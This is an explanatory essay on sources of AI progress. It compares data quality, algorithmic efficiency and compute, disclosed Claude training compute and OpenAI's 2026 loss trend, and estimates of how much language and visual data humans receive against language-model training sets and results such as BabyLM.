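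The gain from better text may also shrink as models grow. Useless text does more harm to a small network, which has limited capacity, than to a large one, which can learn what is useful from a lot of mediocre text. Strict filtering can even make a large model worse, because it leaves so little text that the model must train on it dozens of times. Patel and Han say this usually works worse than using a larger collection of lower average quality. They add that leading developers train on up to 100 times as many tokens as the Chinchilla rule suggests, which makes discarding text even more harmful.

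Evidence from larger models loosely fits this caveat. Gundlach and colleagues cite another team's comparison of web collections at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. Most of the older collections were within a factor of three of one another, but that team claimed a tenfold gain for its own new collection. Replacing Gundlach and colleagues' allowance of 3 for better text with Patel and Han's 12 would raise the total for small models from 76 to about 300, still far short of 22,000.

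If better text has driven most of the gain in pretraining, progress could slow when there is no more good text to find. Companies widely use text written by AI models to extend their supply, but Patel and Han did not test it, and they regard its value as a crucial open question. They also relay a counterargument from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated AI researchers might improve text quickly, because they could test a new filter by training a small model on the filtered text.

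### The training compute of Claude models

Outsiders usually have to guess how much compute a company used for a model. In December 2026, Anthropic's Kaplan disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that were more capable than any earlier model. Kaplan added that public estimates of the compute behind Claude have typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. The claim carries some weight because Kaplan was the first author of the 2020 scaling laws and has few reasons to play down scale.

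A budget of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 320 times GPT-3's. GPT-3 was six years old by then, so compute grew no more than 2.6-fold a year between it and these Claude models. At 4.1-fold a year, compute would have grown almost 5,000-fold over the same period. The models come from different companies, so this comparison is only a rough guide to the pace of the whole field. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, it would account for about two thirds of the growth in effective compute.

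The disclosure also affects the estimates, because outsiders who overstate a model's training compute attribute too much of its capability to compute. If a model used a third of the compute they assumed, its methods were three times as efficient as they calculated.

The premise that methods matter less than compute looks wrong for the training runs of the recent Claude models, but it looks more plausible once research is included. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies find better methods by running experiments, and experiments take compute. *My picture of the present in AI* likewise treats both compute for experiments and researchers' work as inputs to algorithmic progress. If the most valuable methods show little benefit in small models, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, companies need fairly large experiments to recognize them.

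A company with less compute would therefore have smaller training runs and also find better methods more slowly. No published estimate of compute's share of progress includes both effects. The leftover method attributes every improvement in efficiency to something other than compute, even when finding it took thousands of experimental runs.

Pretraining efficiency also leaves out much of what changed after 2024. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times the pretraining compute, though it required much more inference compute. Ivanov found that about half of the recent gains among open reasoning models came without any fall in loss. Those gains came partly from better methods and partly from extra compute for reinforcement learning and longer answers.

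### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

The losses that Pachocki published for 13 OpenAI models raise the same question over a shorter period. Cotra and Denain date the break in the trend to February 2026, after which loss fell 7.1 times as fast as before. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

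METR calls the acceleration very striking, and Mowshowitz takes OpenAI's figures as further evidence that AI progress is speeding up and will probably keep speeding up. He also quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks gains in compute efficiency, more than compute itself, make up a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

A less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, and that METR was mistaken to leave this explanation out. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and then used computing capacity that had grown in the meantime.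 gw estimates that GPT-6.2 came five or six months after Spud, which would be long enough for another large training run, since outsiders think these take three or four months. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but argues that other explanations should have to be more convincing than this one.

A rough calculation favours gw. Suppose effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the example at the start, and loss on OpenAI's code follows the Chinchilla exponent. The reducible loss would then fall by 32% a year. OpenAI's loss was about 0.90 before the break. If the lowest loss any model could reach were between 0.3 and 0.5, total loss would fall by 0.13 to 0.19 in a year. The measured rate since February, 0.156 a year, is within that range, while the earlier rate of 0.022 is far below it. Outsiders don't know the minimum loss for this text, and code may have a different exponent,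 but the slow progress before the break seems to need more explanation than the faster progress since.

Anthropic's losses provide a partial check. If something had sped up pretraining everywhere, such as AI systems doing more of the research, both companies should show a clear break. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. Part of the difference, according to the same report, may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. So catching up probably explains much of why OpenAI's break was so sharp, though perhaps not all of it. The rates can't be compared directly because the companies measured loss on different text.

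Capability scores have no matching break in early 2026. According to Techkoll's summary of a METR research note, this may be because models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens. If OpenAI first improved its models' reasoning and later their predictions, overall capability could have risen steadily while the source of the gains changed.

The capability scores do show earlier speedups, but these look like separate events at separate companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 speedup on the Epoch Capabilities Index came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's scores began to rise about twice as fast only in late 2025. Some people attribute the later speedup to AI agents that help with programming, but nostalgebraist suspects that it came from the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning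 that OpenAI had made a year or more earlier. Each company sped up once, so the two speedups don't add up to a fourfold acceleration of the whole field.

If gw and nostalgebraist are right, some progress comes in steps, when a company adopts a better method or fixes a neglected part of its training. A trend fitted across one of those steps would then exaggerate how fast progress is accelerating. Knowing the training compute for each of OpenAI's 13 models would help settle this, because we could check whether loss fell faster in 2026 for the same amount of compute or only because the training runs got larger.

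## How much data a person takes in by adulthood

The argument from scale also claims that brains show the same relation between scale and ability as AI systems do. To test that claim for data, we need to know how much data a person takes in, which depends heavily on what we count. By age 20, a person has heard and read at least ten thousand times fewer words than a leading language model trains on, and possibly millions of times fewer. But by one common estimate, their eyes have sent the brain more bytes than the model's training text contains.

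### Words heard and read

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that children hear between about 100,000 and a million words a month, depending on how much people talk around them. At those rates, a 20-year-old has heard between 24 million and 240 million words, which Frank gives as roughly 3 × 10⁷ and 2 × 10⁸. Reading can add another 195 million words by age 20, for an upper total of 435 million. This assumes two and a half 100,000-word books a week from the age of five, the rate used in *Figure from Frank (2024) "Bridging the Data Gap"* (mcfrank, 2024), the code for the paper's graph.

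To compare these figures with training sets, we have to convert words to tokens. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses 1.3 tokens per word. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, leading models now train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

| Person at age 20 | Words | Tokens | A 10-trillion-token training set is larger by | A 100-trillion-token training set is larger by |
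|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heard little, read nothing | 24 million | 31 million | 320,000 times | 3.2 million times |
| Heard a lot, read nothing | 240 million | 310 million | 32,000 times | 320,000 times |
| Heard a lot, read a lot | 435 million | 570 million | 18,000 times | 180,000 times |

The gap has grown quickly. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, in 2022, were only about 2,500 times the heavy reader's total.

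Researchers get the monthly rates by recording children and scaling up. They used to record for only an hour or a few hours, and parents may talk more than usual when observed. Now the child often wears a small recorder for a whole day, and software estimates who is speaking and when. In *Everyday language input and production in 1001 children from 6 continents*, Bergelson, Soderstrom and colleagues (2023) combined over 40,000 hours of such recordings of children aged 2 to 48 months from 12 countries.

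That study measured how often adults vocalized near the child, not how many words they said, so it doesn't give a lifetime total. Frank's lower rate comes from an earlier study of North American babies. For every 100 extra adult vocalizations an hour, children produced 27 more of their own, and this difference grew with age. The mother's education made no detectable difference. This suggests that the amount of adult talk, or something associated with it, matters. But a talkative child may also draw more talk out of adults, and Bergelson and colleagues measured how much children spoke, not how well.

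Different methods give similar totals for early childhood. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) lists three ranges for the words a child has heard by age five: 15 to 55 million, 10 to 35 million, and Frank's 6 to 60 million. Frank's upper rate, about 33,000 words a day, is within the range of 20,000 to 38,000 that *Quantity and Diversity* (Montag, Jones and Smith, 2018) cites for averages, and that paper cites as many as 50,000 for some children. All the totals for age 20 assume that these rates hold for another fifteen years, but nobody has measured whether they do.

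Better measurement could not close the gap, though. *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours every day would hear only 105 million words by age four.

Most of the words a child hears are also repeats. In the 6.5 million words of recorded speech to young children that Montag and colleagues analyzed, the most common 1% of distinct words made up 82% of the total. "You" occurred about 309,000 times and "bronze" once. A child who hears 20,000 words a day would take most of a year to hear that much speech. Doubling the amount of talk mainly adds more of the common words, with a few more chances to hear rare ones.

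These ratios compare only inputs. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens has also learned dozens of languages and far more facts than any person knows, so it needed some of its extra data for things that no person learns. But Frank points out that even a child who hears very little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school. The top row of the table is the relevant one for abilities like that.

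### What the eyes send to the brain

Language is only a small part of what reaches a child's brain. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that the rest makes training on text look meagre. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a talk at ETH Zurich, estimated what a four-year-old has received through the eyes and compared it with the training text of a typical language model:

child: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million nerve fibres × 1 byte per second ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

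model: 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A person would need about 400,000 years to read that much text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce anything like human intelligence. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he has raised a reported $1 billion for a company developing models that instead learn how the physical world behaves, partly from video.

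The number of waking hours can't be far wrong, because four years contain only 35,000 hours. The result depends mostly on how much data each nerve fibre carries. Two years earlier, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun assumed that the optic nerve carries 20 million bytes a second instead of 2 million. That gave a total of 10¹⁵ bytes for the child, about 50 times as much as the training text he used for comparison. With the lower rate and today's larger training sets, the child's total and the training text are about equal.

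The result also depends on where along the path from eye to brain we count. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the capacity of the cones, the light-sensitive cells for colour and detail, at about 1.6 billion bits a second in each eye. They put the capacity of each optic nerve at 100 million bits a second or less, so the retina compresses the signal at least tenfold. *The restless brain* gives much lower rates, with a million bits a second leaving the retina and 10,000 reaching the layer of the visual cortex that receives the signal.

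The table multiplies each rate by LeCun's 16,000 hours. It doubles rates that the sources give for a single eye, and also doubles those in *The restless brain*.

| What we count | Bytes per second, both eyes | Total by age four |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the cones (Zheng and Meister) | 400 million | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Highest capacity of the optic nerves (Zheng and Meister) | 25 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
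| LeCun's assumption in 2024 | 20 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Output of the retina, scaled up from guinea pigs | 2.5 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| LeCun's assumption in 2026 | 2 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Output of the retina (*The restless brain*) | 250,000 | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
| Input to the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 2,500 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |

The guinea pig figure is the best support for LeCun's newer estimate. Live Science reported on a study that calculated, from the firing patterns of the retina's output cells, that a whole guinea pig retina sends about 875,000 bits a second. A human retina has about ten times as many output cells, which suggests roughly 10 million bits a second. So 10¹⁴ bytes is a reasonable estimate of what leaves a child's eyes in four years. But it isn't clear why we should count the data at that point. At the cones, the child has received about 250 times as much data as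 the model, and at the visual cortex about 1/600 as much.

By age 20, a person has been awake for roughly 105,000 hours. At LeCun's newer rate, they have taken in about 7.6 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which is eight times his figure for the model's text but only two and a half times a training set of 100 trillion tokens. This comparison leaves out the pictures that many current models also train on.

### Repetition in what people see and hear

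By LeCun's count, a child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 120 million bytes, nearly all of which repeat what arrived in the first second. LeCun accepts that video is far more repetitive than text but calls this "a feature, not a bug". A learner can only find patterns where one part of the data helps to predict another, so it could find none in visual noise where every dot is random.

Bytes are a poor unit for measuring how much a person has to learn from. An hour of noise, an hour of looking at a blank wall and an hour in a playground could all come to the same number of bytes, but only the playground would teach a child much. Learning depends on how many new regularities the data contain, and we have no way to measure that.

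The data count for speech depends heavily on the format. *Data and "tokens" a 30 year old human "trains" on* estimates hearing from the data rate of a music CD, 1.41 million bits a second, or 635 million bytes an hour. If a child hears 2,000 words in an hour, a typed transcript takes up about 12,000 bytes. The recording is about 50,000 times larger because it also captures the voices, the speakers' mood and the noise of the room. Some of that helps a child learn what words mean, but it would be odd to say that the child had 50,000 times as much language as someone who read the transcript.

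### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister take the opposite approach and count only the information that people visibly use. A fast typist copies two words a second, or about ten letters. English is predictable enough that each letter carries only about one bit of information, so the typist handles about 10 bits a second. Memory champions can look through a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds and recall the order, which works out at 18 bits a second. Most of the activities in Zheng and Meister's survey fall between 5 and 50 bits a second.

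At 10 bits a second, a person would take in less than 4 billion bytes in a hundred years, even without sleeping. Counting only waking hours, a 20-year-old has taken in about half a billion bytes. If we also count LeCun's 20 trillion words of training text at one bit per letter, the model has had about 26,000 times as much data as the person. In the comparison at the optic nerve, the person had eight times as much data as the model.

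By design, the low figure counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains. It includes which key the typist presses but not how hard. It also omits experiences that people never report or act on, though these could still change their brains.

Zheng and Meister reply that this kind of learning adds very little information. In one experiment, researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, and the kittens' visual cortex partly reorganized to match. These kittens saw edges across only a 40-degree range of angles, instead of the usual 180 degrees. Learning that range perfectly adds log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits.

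This reply is mistaken because a learner may need to see far more data than it keeps. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin a thousand times and finds that it lands heads about 70% of the time. That result can be stored in a few bits, but the person needed hundreds of tosses to get it. Sample efficiency concerns the number of tosses needed. The kittens, too, must have seen many edges before their brains changed. Ten bits a second is therefore better read as a rough floor on the data a person learns from, with the raw signal from the eyes as a ceiling. For a 20-year-old, the ceiling is more than a million times the floor.

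### Counting images instead of bytes

Vision researchers often measure visual input in images, as they do for their networks' training sets. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, estimated that a five-year-old's gaze has settled on something 254 million times, and converted this to between 10.6 and 84.8 million images. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) instead assumes that the brain learns from ten images a second, which gives a newborn animal about 430,000 images on its first day. At that rate, Huber and colleagues' five-year-old would have seen about a billion.

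On either count, the gap between people and machines is much smaller than it is for words. Huber and colleagues report that most of the networks that recognize distorted pictures as well as people do had trained on 14 million to 3.6 billion images. By their estimate, a five-year-old has seen between three quarters of 14 million and six times that number, which is 40 to 340 times fewer than 3.6 billion.

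Huber and colleagues also tested whether years of looking make people better at recognizing distorted pictures. They showed 146 children aged 4 to 15 a series of pictures, some blurred or covered in specks, for 0.3 seconds each, and asked which of 16 kinds of object each picture showed. Children aged 4 to 6 already did better on the distorted pictures than networks trained on 1.3 million images. If this ability came from the amount of visual experience, it should have been poor at that age and improved a lot later.

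The vision transformer study gave networks the same kind of surroundings as newborn chicks, with a single object to look at, instead of counting how much data each took in. The networks still learned to represent the object well, and the study concludes that they don't need more data than the chicks. Giving both learners the same experience is a fairer test than comparing two estimates in different units, but so far it covers only a very simple skill.

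*The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person's sensory input by adulthood, converted to tokens, comes to tens to hundreds of billions. If the figure is 100 billion, a model trained on 30 trillion tokens has taken in 300 times as much data as a person, compared with more than 50,000 times as much when we count only words.

### People born blind or deaf

Blind and deaf people, who receive much less sensory data, offer a way to test whether that data should count. *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that they may lack skills that depend on the missing sense but have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the billions of sensory tokens are "not really the thing making humans smart".

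Blindness removes most of the raw data a person takes in. *Data and "tokens" a 30 year old human "trains" on* estimates that people receive about 162 million bytes a second through sight, 4 million through touch and 0.2 million through hearing. The figures for sight and touch come from counting receptors, and the one for hearing comes from the data rate of a CD. By these estimates, someone born blind would receive about a fortieth of the usual total. In the Chinchilla formula, cutting the training data to a fortieth makes the loss from limited data three to four times larger. We don't know that brains follow such a formula, but if general intelligence depended on bytes in a similar way, people born blind should be at an obvious disadvantage in reasoning and language, yet they study, write and program like other people.

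The article cites no studies, and a precise comparison is difficult. Many intelligence tests include visual puzzles, so researchers have to compare blind and sighted people mainly on the verbal parts. The claim about deaf people is weaker. According to the article, those who rely on signing and reading take in far less language than the 200 million tokens it estimates for hearing people. But sign languages are full languages, and a deaf child with signing parents has conversation from birth. Such a child may miss a lot of overheard talk, but the total is not necessarily tiny.

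Deafblind people seem to provide the strongest case. The best known, Helen Keller, graduated from college and wrote a dozen books, but she could see and hear until an illness at 19 months. At LeCun's rate, her eyes had by then sent her brain about 4.6 × 10¹³ bytes, or 40% of what a four-year-old has received, and she had also heard more than a year and a half of speech. People who are deafblind from birth are a cleaner test in principle, but the conditions that cause their deafblindness often affect the brain as well.

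Another reply is that blind people can still touch things and act on them. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, separate learning by observation from learning by action, and note that a learner who only observes has trouble telling causes from coincidences. A blind baby can still drop a cup, hear it land and feel for it on the floor. LeCun suggests that touch may supply about as many bytes as vision, though he doesn't show how he got this figure. If so, blindness removes only about half the data, and in the Chinchilla formula, halving the data raises the loss from limited data by only 20% to 30%.

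If this reply is right, people still need experience of the physical world, but they don't need 10¹⁴ bytes of video. If a person can learn as much from a few objects within reach as from a whole visual scene, the amount of raw data isn't what matters. Blind people also learn a great deal from sighted people, who can tell them in a few words what someone has seen, including the colours of things and the layout of places they haven't visited.

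Losing language early does far more lasting harm, even though words carry far less data. As typed text, all the words a child hears by age five would fill at most about 360 million bytes, less than 1/300,000 of LeCun's figure for the eyes by age four. More than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, most of whom can't sign when the child is born, and some of these children go for years without full access to any language. Those who first learn one late in childhood often still struggle with its grammar as adults, even after decades of daily signing. These children also miss conversation, stories and much of their schooling, so we can't attribute the harm to the missing words alone. But years of later signing don't fully make up for the loss, so the timing of the data must matter as well as the amount.

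## Why people learn from less data than language models

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. If one learner reaches that level after D₁ tokens and another after D₂, the first is D₂/D₁ times as sample-efficient. The ratio is meaningful only if both learners have the same task and target level, and we count their data in the same way. It also depends on what each learner already knew. A pianist who learns the organ in a month, for example, could already play a keyboard instrument.

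People and models can be compared by how much data they need to learn from scratch, counting everything since birth or since the network's parameters were random, or by how much new practice they need to learn one more skill. People seem to need less in both cases, but the evidence is much better for learning from scratch.

### Patel's argument

In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that models may not have become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and that they improved mainly because companies gave them more and better data. He counts reinforcement learning as a way of making data, because the model learns from its own successful attempts. It tries each problem hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

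Patel argues that language models need more data than people do, both to learn from scratch and to add a skill. By adulthood, a person has met about 200 million tokens of language, at least 50,000 times fewer than a leading model trains on. To teach models new skills, companies that sell training data hire specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files and lawyers who draft realistic securities filings. Each skill takes at least hundreds of experts to write sample work and grading rules, whereas an educated person can learn a new programming language with far fewer teachers.

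This second part of the argument uses job advertisements and revenue as evidence, but neither measures how many examples a model needed to reach a particular standard. A company may hire hundreds of lawyers because it wants a model that can handle every kind of filing, which no single lawyer can do.

Patel's other example is driving. A teenager learns in about 20 hours, and he estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of experience of the physical world. Mileages in a post on the forum LessWrong allow a rough check. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its software, and Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours for Tesla and 7 million for Waymo. A 16-year-old has been awake for roughly 80,000 hours, so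 Tesla has about 4,000 times as much experience to draw on and Waymo about 80 times as much, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

Self-driving cars need more data than human learners partly for reasons other than learning ability. A car has to drive better than a 16-year-old after 20 hours of lessons before anyone can sell it, so some of the extra data goes towards meeting that higher standard. According to the post, the network also has to fit in the car. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at most, and a small network needs more data than a large one to perform equally well.

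Byrnes accepts that a teenager's earlier life counts as training, but thinks the example still holds. He argues that no known general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, he says, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The post's author replied that there was a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That would still be several hundred times as much driving as a teenager gets.

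### Whether larger models would close the gap

Another reply to Patel is that today's models are too small. Larger models need less data to reach a given loss, and Patel roughly estimates that the largest models have 5 trillion parameters while the brain has 100 trillion synapses. He answers that even unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by only about a factor of ten. In the Chinchilla formula for loss, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, increasing the number of parameters (N) shrinks only the A/N^α term, so a model with unlimited parameters would still need enough data (D) to make B/D^β small.

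At the best split of compute, α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. The loss from limited size is then β/α times the loss from limited data, so the reducible loss is

(1 + β/α) × B/D^β

Now let the number of parameters grow without limit. The loss from limited size disappears, so the model can reach the same total with a smaller amount of data, D′:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The answer depends only on the two exponents, so it is the same for a compute-optimal model of any size. It is 8.5 with the published constants and 7.1 with the refitted ones. If both exponents were one third, as Liu and Gore's theory predicts, it would be exactly 8.

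For a limited increase, by a factor of k, the same steps give a saving of (1 + (β/α)(1 − k^(−α)))^(1/β):

| Parameters multiplied by | Data needed falls by (published constants) | Data needed falls by (refitted constants) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 times | 3.5 times |
| 100 | 6.0 times | 5.3 times |
| 1,000 | 7.3 times | 6.3 times |
| Unlimited | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |

Increasing the number of parameters from 5 trillion to 100 trillion would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about 4.5, while people learn from 50,000 times less data than the models. If people followed a curve with the same slope as the models, the coefficient B would have to be about 21 times smaller to explain that gap.

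For a network of unlimited size trained on Patel's 200 million tokens, the formula with its published constants predicts a loss of 1.69 + 410.7/(2 × 10⁸)^0.28, or about 3.6, compared with 1.94 for Chinchilla. It also predicts a loss of 3.6 for a compute-optimal model with about 70 million parameters trained on 1.7 billion tokens. That model would be smaller than the smallest GPT-2, which had 124 million parameters. To match Chinchilla's predicted loss, the unlimited network would need about 300 billion tokens, or 1,500 lifetimes of language.

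These figures apply the formula far outside the range it was fitted to. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models trained on at least 5 billion tokens, 25 times the number used here. They also assumed that a model trains on each token only once, while a person can reread a page or think back over a conversation.

Equal loss is also an odd standard for comparing people with language models. According to the LessWrong post, language models from 2022 already predicted text better than humans do. If so, a person's loss on web text would be well above a modern model's, and the data gap at equal loss would be smaller than Patel's numbers suggest. Part of people's advantage would then come from doing more with worse predictions. The formula can rule out model size as the explanation for the gap in loss, but it doesn't measure how much ability a brain gets from a given amount of data.

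### What extra compute buys when data are fixed

Until recently, developers had little reason to use data sparingly because there was always more text, but that is changing. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold a year while the supply of web text grows by 3%. They therefore tested how low the loss could go with no limit on compute but only 200 million tokens of web text, which is also Patel's figure for a lifetime of language.

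The simplest way to use more compute is to train on the same text repeatedly. For up to about four passes, this works almost as well as training on new text. After that, the network increasingly memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting other text, which is called overfitting. Larger networks overfit sooner. In Kim and colleagues' standard setup, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

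Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models to measure this cost. They added a penalty to the Chinchilla formula, which in its simplest form is

P × R × N/U

Here R is the number of passes after the first, N the number of parameters, U the number of different tokens, and P a constant fitted to the results. The penalty grows with every pass and with the size of the model relative to its data. For a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and 500 million different tokens, the original formula, which treats repeated text as new, gives 700 million parameters and ten passes. That model had a perplexity of 20.4, worse than the 19.0 of a model chosen by the same formula for half the compute. With the full budget, a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes reached 17.7.

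Weight decay reduces overfitting by shrinking every parameter slightly at each training step, so the network keeps large values only where training repeatedly reinforces them. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay, and with that change, loss fell steadily as models grew. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%.

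Kim and colleagues got a further gain from ensembles, in which they trained several networks on the same text from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. One possible reason is that each network learns a different subset of the useful patterns.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | Data saved compared with the standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with the best size and number of passes | 3.75 | none |
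| Strong weight decay, unlimited parameters | 3.43 | 2.3 times |
| Unlimited ensemble of unlimited networks | 3.17 | 5.2 times |

The last two rows are extrapolations. The best system the team trained, five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, cut the data needed by a factor of 3.75. (The losses aren't comparable with the 3.6 above, because the text and the way it was split into tokens were different.) Curves fitted to results from datasets of 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens had almost the same slope for all three methods, so the data savings should stay about the same with larger datasets.

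Multiplying this factor of 5.2 by the 8.5 from unlimited parameters gives 44. This overstates the data saving, because the standard method already used models far larger than Chinchilla's rule gives for so little text. Even a 44-fold saving would reduce a gap of 50,000 only to a little over 1,000.

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues took a pretrained version of Llama with 3 billion parameters and trained it in one more skill, using mathematical web pages. The ordinary method used 73 billion tokens and raised the average score on three mathematics tests from 24% to 39%. An ensemble of eight models reached 41% with 4 billion tokens. That is far less data, but it is still as much language as a person encounters in 20 lifetimes, and the tests cover mostly school mathematics. This result is better evidence for Patel's claim about new skills than the job advertisements are.

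A model can also use more compute on each word. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) ran text through the same block of a network many times, which adds computation without adding many parameters. With 10 million words of training text, a model with 16 repetitions averaged 46.2 on three language tests, compared with 45.1 for the best ordinary model. With more repetitions, the score began to fall. As models grew, grammar scores stopped improving fairly early, while scores on a test of knowledge about concepts kept rising.

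### Language models trained on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how well language models learn from amounts of language closer to what a child receives. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child has encountered by early adolescence, or on at most 10 million, which a child has encountered by the age of two to five. The organizers supply a collection of text, though later editions let entrants choose their own. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 56% of the words in the first collection came from transcribed or scripted speech, and that about 40% came from sources meant or suitable for children.

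The main grammar test consists of pairs of sentences, such as "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared results from several years. The best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people agree with the expected answers about 90% of the time, and their majority vote agrees 96% of the time.

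These are good scores for so little text. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues conclude in *Bigger is not always better* (2025) that models can learn robust rules of language from a human-sized amount of data, though often by methods that are implausible for a person. GPT-BERT, for example, learns partly by filling in missing words with the rest of the sentence in view, while a listener has to understand speech as it arrives. An ordinary next-word predictor with GPT-2's design scored only 75% after 100 million words. Most models also go through the text several times.

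The gap between people and language models is much wider on harder grammar. To turn "The boy who is smiling is tired" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front and leave the first in place. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models scored barely above chance on tests of forming questions, whatever text they were trained on, and that increasing the training text from 10 million to 50 million words didn't help. They cite evidence that by age five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process grammar much as adults do.

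The first winners beat Llama 2, which had trained on trillions of tokens, on the challenge's tests. These tests covered grammar, short language-understanding tasks with extra training for each one, and which kinds of rule a model tends to learn. They did not cover most of what people use a large model for, so the result does not show that 100 million words are as good as trillions.

Later editions of the BabyLM challenge tried to make the comparison with children fairer. In 2024, entries that used more compute tended to do better, and some models had gone through the training text hundreds of times. From 2025, the organizers limited entrants to about ten passes through the text. According to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), the 2026 tests also check whether models and human readers have difficulty with the same words, and whether models learn words in a similar order to children.

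The 2025 challenge tried two ways of imitating a child's circumstances, and both failed. One track was for models that learned from pictures as well as text, and the other was for models that learned by interacting with another model. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that no picture entry beat the organizers' baseline models and no interactive entry beat the text-only entries. The organizers merged both tracks into the main ones for 2026, partly because so few people had entered. The results show that nobody has yet found an easy way to benefit from pictures or conversation, but there were too few entries to show that these are useless.

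### Training on speech to children and head-camera video

Perhaps children learn from less because their data are better. Parents use short sentences, repeat themselves and gradually make their speech more complex. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, tested this by training the same small GPT-2 model on about 29 million words from each of three sources:

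| Training text | Grammar test | Agreement with people on word similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded conversations with children | 77.8% | 0.24 |
| Conversations with children written by GPT-4 | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| BabyLM's mixture of sources | 81.8% | 0.42 |

Real speech to children came last on both tests. Training the model on the conversations in order of the child's age gave a grammar score of 73.5%, compared with 74.2% in reverse order and 74.8% in random order. (These runs used a different training schedule, so the scores are lower than in the table.) BabyLM entrants who arranged their text from simple to complex mostly saw no improvement either. Shuffling the sentences within a conversation lowered the scores slightly. Feng and colleagues conclude that children's advantage comes from how they learn, not from better data. The experiment supports this for transcripts, but a transcript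 leaves out the parent's face and tone of voice, and the toy that parent and child are both looking at.

*Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) trained models on transcripts of family recordings from 20 English-speaking homes. The largest transcript had about 725,000 tokens, and all 20 together had 2.8 million. GPT-2's grammar score rose from 55% with an average family's transcript to 67% with all of them. Its score on basic knowledge of the world stayed at 50%, no better than guessing. A two-year-old knows that a dropped cup falls, but parents rarely mention it, so a model trained only on their words has little chance of learning it.

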